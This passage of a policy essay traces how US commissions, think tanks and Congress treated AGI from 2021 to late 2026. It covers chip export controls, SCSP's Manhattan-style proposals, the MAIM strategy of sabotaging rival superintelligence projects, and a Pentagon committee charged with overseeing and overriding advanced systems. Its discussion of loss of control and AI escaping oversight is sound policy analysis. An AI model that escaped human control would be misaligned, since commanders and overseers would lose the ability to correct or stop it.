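In a September 2021 Twitter post that EPIC reproduced, the commission said its work had inspired "hundreds of bills". That is a weak measure of its influence on Congress, because most bills never become law.

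The defense act for fiscal year 2022 is better evidence. *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, traces several of the act's provisions to the commission, including new investment in AI, career paths for digital specialists, faster purchasing and a recruiting officer for digital talent. The CNAS researchers regret that Congress left out the Digital Service Academy and did too little for research infrastructure. Congress also created a similar commission for biotechnology. None of the provisions they describe concerns AGI.

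The export controls of October 2022 probably mattered more than any of these laws. The Wire China (2025) reconstructed the history of the controls from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The first Trump administration had used an obscure regulation, the foreign direct product rule, to stop foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei if they relied on American tools or know-how. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, said this showed that Washington could cut China off from advanced chips. Researchers at CSET, which Jason Matheny then led, were reaching similar conclusions in their reports.

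By 2021 McGuire, Matheny and three of those CSET researchers (Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan) were working for President Biden, at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Gregory Allen, the China specialist the commissioners had cited, called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

The officials went further than the commission, which had proposed denying China advanced chipmaking equipment but blocking finished chips only from use in "malicious AI applications" (quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation). The October rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China at all. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the new policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

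The commissioners had also wanted to stay at least two generations ahead in chips. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected that kind of goal at an SCSP conference three weeks before the rules came out. He said a lead of "a couple of generations" was no longer enough and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Transformer reports that fear of China reaching AGI first was part of the motive for these controls. The officials who spoke to The Wire China mostly said they wanted to protect America's lead in AI and its military advantages, and the controls came a month before ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true, since officials who worried about AGI could support the controls without giving that as their reason.

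The lead was also hard to keep. Nvidia soon designed weaker chips that it could legally sell to China, and officials took a year to ban those too. In August 2025 the second Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

### Matheny, Horvitz and Jassy

Matheny left the White House in 2022 to become president of RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. In April 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed a licensing system for powerful AI models, with attention to the computing power used to train them. RAND researchers later helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Politico. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

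Licensing is a much stronger measure than anything the commissioners asked for in their passage on AGI. Matheny may have privately wanted more when he signed the final report, or he may have become more worried during the two years of rapid progress between the report and his testimony.

In May 2023, Eric Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had said in 2015 that he didn't expect people to lose control of AI. He may not have changed his mind, since someone can think a disaster unlikely but still worth preventing. Even so, nothing in the commission's work gave the danger such prominence.

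In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, Horvitz said that guidance, regulation and reliability controls would help the field advance faster. He and his fellow commissioners had made nearly the same case for testing in 2021, when they argued that nobody would adopt AI that kept failing.

Commissioner Andy Jassy's interest in AGI was commercial. He became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, and two years later he put Rohit Prasad, the lead scientist for the company's voice assistant, in charge of a team with AGI in its name. Amazon was now trying to build AGI, which the commission had covered in a short passage.

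### The AGI memo

In January 2025 SCSP sent its advice to the incoming administration. The web edition is titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, and the print-format version is six pages long.

SCSP did not define AGI but cited *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers that rates general systems by how they compare with people. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, while a "virtuoso" one outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults. *Levels of AGI* puts ChatGPT at the emerging level, the lower of the two. SCSP could therefore write that virtuoso AGI had not arrived but that the "next level" would probably come that year. These levels are a sensible way to describe gradual progress, but they also let an author write about "AGI" without saying whether the word means a good chatbot or a machine that can do nearly any job.

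SCSP wanted several AGI programmes to run in parallel, modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its main proposals were:

- a large AGI computing centre on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge of building it quickly;
- a six-month steering committee reporting directly to the President, like the 1940 committee of scientists whose work led to radar and the bomb;
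- a national bank to lend money for AGI infrastructure;
- plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned into weapons;
- stricter export controls, better cybersecurity, and rules to protect model weights, the numbers that a developer would need to copy a trained model.

The table sets the memo beside the commission's passage on AGI, in both the January 2021 draft and the final report.

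| Subject | The commission, 2021 | SCSP, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | AI that goes beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise" | No definition; a citation to a scale of levels |
| Timing | Breakthroughs "decades away" | The next level within the year |
| Source for the timing | None in the draft | A blog post by Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| Who is building it | "Some efforts", with two articles about companies | The United States and China, in open competition |
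| What the country should do | Study it and work to achieve it | Start several Manhattan-style programmes |
| Danger | None in the draft; acknowledged in the final report | Theft, proliferation and weapons in rivals' hands |
| Keeping control | Research on value alignment, in the final report only | Nothing about losing control of an American system |

The forecast for AGI went from decades away to months away, but it was barely better sourced. Altman knew far more about OpenAI's models than the commissioners did in 2021, but he ran a company that needed investors to believe in those models.

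The words "alignment" and "safety" don't appear in the memo, and "controllable" appears once, describing the goals of a Chinese laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The memo recommends international cooperation on AGI security, including standards to "mitigate global risks". Those risks could include a loss of control, but the recommendation appears in a list about espionage, theft and exports.

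A six-page memo on competition can't cover everything, and people who expect AGI soon might reasonably put security first, but the memo did cover an infrastructure bank and the debate over open-source models. It also proposed putting an AGI system on a military base, where losing control of it would be especially dangerous.

SCSP gave more evidence about China than the commissioners had given for AGI in 2021. It named two Chinese research institutes that openly aimed to build AGI, and noted that in 2022 China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States. It also acknowledged that American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023.

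The two institutes are weaker evidence of a shared race than they seem. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who runs one of them, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a general system must be able to interact with the physical world. He may well want to build AGI, but with a different approach from the one American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on.

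### How Schmidt's warnings changed

Schmidt wrote more freely in his books than in the final report. He published *The Age of AI* with Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher in November 2021, a month after the commission closed. It is mainly about machines that reach conclusions by methods people can't follow, and how that would affect knowledge, politics and war. *Genesis* (2024), which he wrote with Kissinger and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, is more about how people could live with machines more intelligent than themselves, and how to give such machines human values.

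His public warnings also grew stronger, though for some time they were mostly about misuse. In April 2023 he opposed a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models because he thought it would benefit China. A month later he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AI posed an existential risk, by which he meant that a great many people could be hurt or killed. He gave cyberattacks and biology as examples.

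In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a statement to the Senate that November, Schmidt predicted that AI models would become 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful within a decade. He called the threats "more concerning than I ever thought possible". He thought a skilled attacker could easily remove the safeguards that developers were adding at the end of training. He proposed capability thresholds. If a model could do a specified dangerous thing, he said, "then we should stop and consider" how to handle it.

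A threshold like this could also catch a system that was becoming hard to control, if somebody wrote the right test. But Schmidt didn't say who would write the tests or who could order a developer to stop. He expected that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, would soon match a senior project manager, and wrote that "we will simply apply the same laws we have for humans" to them. Those laws can hold an agent's owner responsible after it does harm, but they don't help the owner stop it.

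In the same statement he urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster and repeated the commission's request for $32 billion. He did not use the term AGI. In December 2024 he addressed the problem of control more directly, telling ABC News that once a system could improve itself, people should seriously think about unplugging it.

### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

Schmidt addressed the subject most directly in March 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper defined superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and examined how great powers would behave as it approached. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers and the Pentagon. Six weeks before the paper appeared, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper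 advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

Their main idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. It works in four steps:

1. One country starts a rapid push for superintelligence.
2. Its rivals see two possible results. If the builders keep control of the system, they may dominate everyone else. If they lose control, everyone is in danger.
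3. Either prospect gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres or power plants if those fail.
4. Since every government can foresee this, none of them risks the push.

In 2021 the commissioners wrote as if the winner of the AI competition would be safe from its own machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later treated loss of control as a matter of military strategy. On their account, China would have a legitimate interest in how carefully American companies work.

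Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since China would notice such an effort and try to stop it. This is awkward for Schmidt, because SCSP had recommended Manhattan-style programmes two months earlier. The conflict is only partial. SCSP was writing about AGI at several levels and partly about buying applications, and it had already suggested sabotaging hostile systems. It also asked for cybersecurity standards to protect American AGI from sabotage, but did not discuss whether a Manhattan-style programme might provoke an attack. A single AGI centre on a military base near Washington is close to the kind of target that the three expected a rival to attack.

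AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the main objection to MAIM, which is that governments may not be able to see what they are supposed to deter. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one answering customers' questions. For example, China might decide to sabotage any American project that uses more than a certain amount of electricity. If researchers then found a method that needed a tenth as much, the dangerous project would stay under the limit, while China would attack a harmless data centre that exceeded it.

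The second mistake could start a war, and it closely resembles the misread signals that the commissioners worried about in their chapter on autonomous weapons. Spies inside a laboratory might make both mistakes less likely, but each side would try hard to keep the other's spies out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. An American president who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't understand why China has attacked a data centre, and may retry the project or retaliate. The arrangement is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep making powerful AI easier to build. But the paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

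Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the deterrence argument into separate claims, which is useful because the argument can fail in several ways. A government might not fear its rival's project enough to attack it, the attack might not work, or the rival might rebuild instead of backing down.

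Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to the critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments can only try to make them less dangerous. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage but a weaker reason to rely on it, because a government can want to stop a project without knowing where it is or how advanced it is.

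In August 2025 Schmidt changed emphasis again. He wrote in The New York Times, with the researcher Selina Xu, that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI. He worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it would let China win by putting existing AI to use, which closely resembles the commission's argument of 2021. Schmidt did not strictly contradict himself, since one can believe both that superintelligence would be dangerous and that companies are neglecting simpler uses of AI. But his concern about losing to China hardly changed in four years, while his forecasts and advice about AGI changed several times.

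### Another commission and another Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI central to its advice before SCSP did. Its annual report to Congress, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as surpassing anything China had created.

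The U.S.-China commissioners took AGI seriously enough to make it their top recommendation, but they still wrote about it as something to get first. A commission can therefore take AGI very seriously without focusing on its danger, so a failure to take AGI seriously may not explain why Schmidt's commission ignored that danger.

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commissioners on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. The report gave no evidence that China was racing. China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership, but its target of about $190 billion for the size of the industry suggested ordinary industrial ambition. Lovely also objected that the commissioners had no plan for controlling the AGI they wanted.

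The commissioners also made some small but revealing mistakes. They referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model when it is a company. They defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme aiming for the first might finish many years before one aiming for the second.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the recommendation to Reuters, saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. He did not answer Lovely's request for evidence. The historical point is reasonable and would justify watching China closely and keeping a strong research base, but it doesn't show that China was racing or that a lead in AGI would be safe.

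Later evidence mostly supports Lovely on China's government, though less clearly on its companies. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would need. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but have spent far less on it than their American rivals.

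The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, asked what the United States would do after winning. If it got AGI a year before China, it could attack Chinese laboratories, try to negotiate a ban, or enjoy a year of fast growth while China caught up. The commissioners had not chosen among these options, and Schmidt's commission had not defined victory in 2021 either. The omission is more serious for AGI, because a government that has rushed to build it may have very little time to decide.

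### Washington in late 2026

Some American officials still don't think AGI deserves much attention. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, another adviser, has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. That would be a race to sell and use AI, much like the one Schmidt's commission described. The strength of public models in late 2026 makes Krishnan's "proven wrong" very hard to defend, but a policy of selling American technology abroad doesn't depend on his being right.

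RAND has become one of the main places where researchers treat AGI as a security problem. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on how the race between the United States and China might cause instability, and its editors expect that race to intensify. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Mazarr and Agachi compare six possible national strategies and look for steps that would make sense under any of them.

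Several RAND researchers reject the idea that the United States should simply try to develop AGI faster. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race is a serious danger to the country. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war, which makes his plan a direct alternative to MAIM. His plan would still share some of MAIM's difficulty with observation, since each side would want to know that the other was holding back.

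*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that avoids disasters can beat one with better models. Schmidt's commission had also presented safety as a competitive advantage, but mainly because failures would make people reluctant to use AI. Jackson counts the damage itself as a loss, so his argument holds even if the public never loses confidence in AI.

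The White House has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. Leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Congress has given the Pentagon a firmer duty. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress included a version of it in the defense act for fiscal year 2026 as section 1535, under the vaguer name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Lawfare contrasts this section with the act's many provisions on existing AI. SCSP had also proposed a steering committee in January 2025, but to launch AGI programmes, whereas the one in the act mainly studies the technology and writes policy.

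AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the full text. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months. Congress told it to:

- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and when;
- assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and plan defenses against their use of it;
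- write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- examine whether commanders could still oversee such systems and override them.

Schmidt's commission could have done nearly all of this under its own mandate. The last task comes closest to addressing loss of control, and Congress had asked for nothing so specific in 2018. Section 1535 doesn't define AGI or mention alignment, and it requires guardrails to keep people involved in decisions only "to the extent practical". The committee's named members are all Pentagon officials, who will judge whether the armed forces can safely use systems that many of them will want. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.
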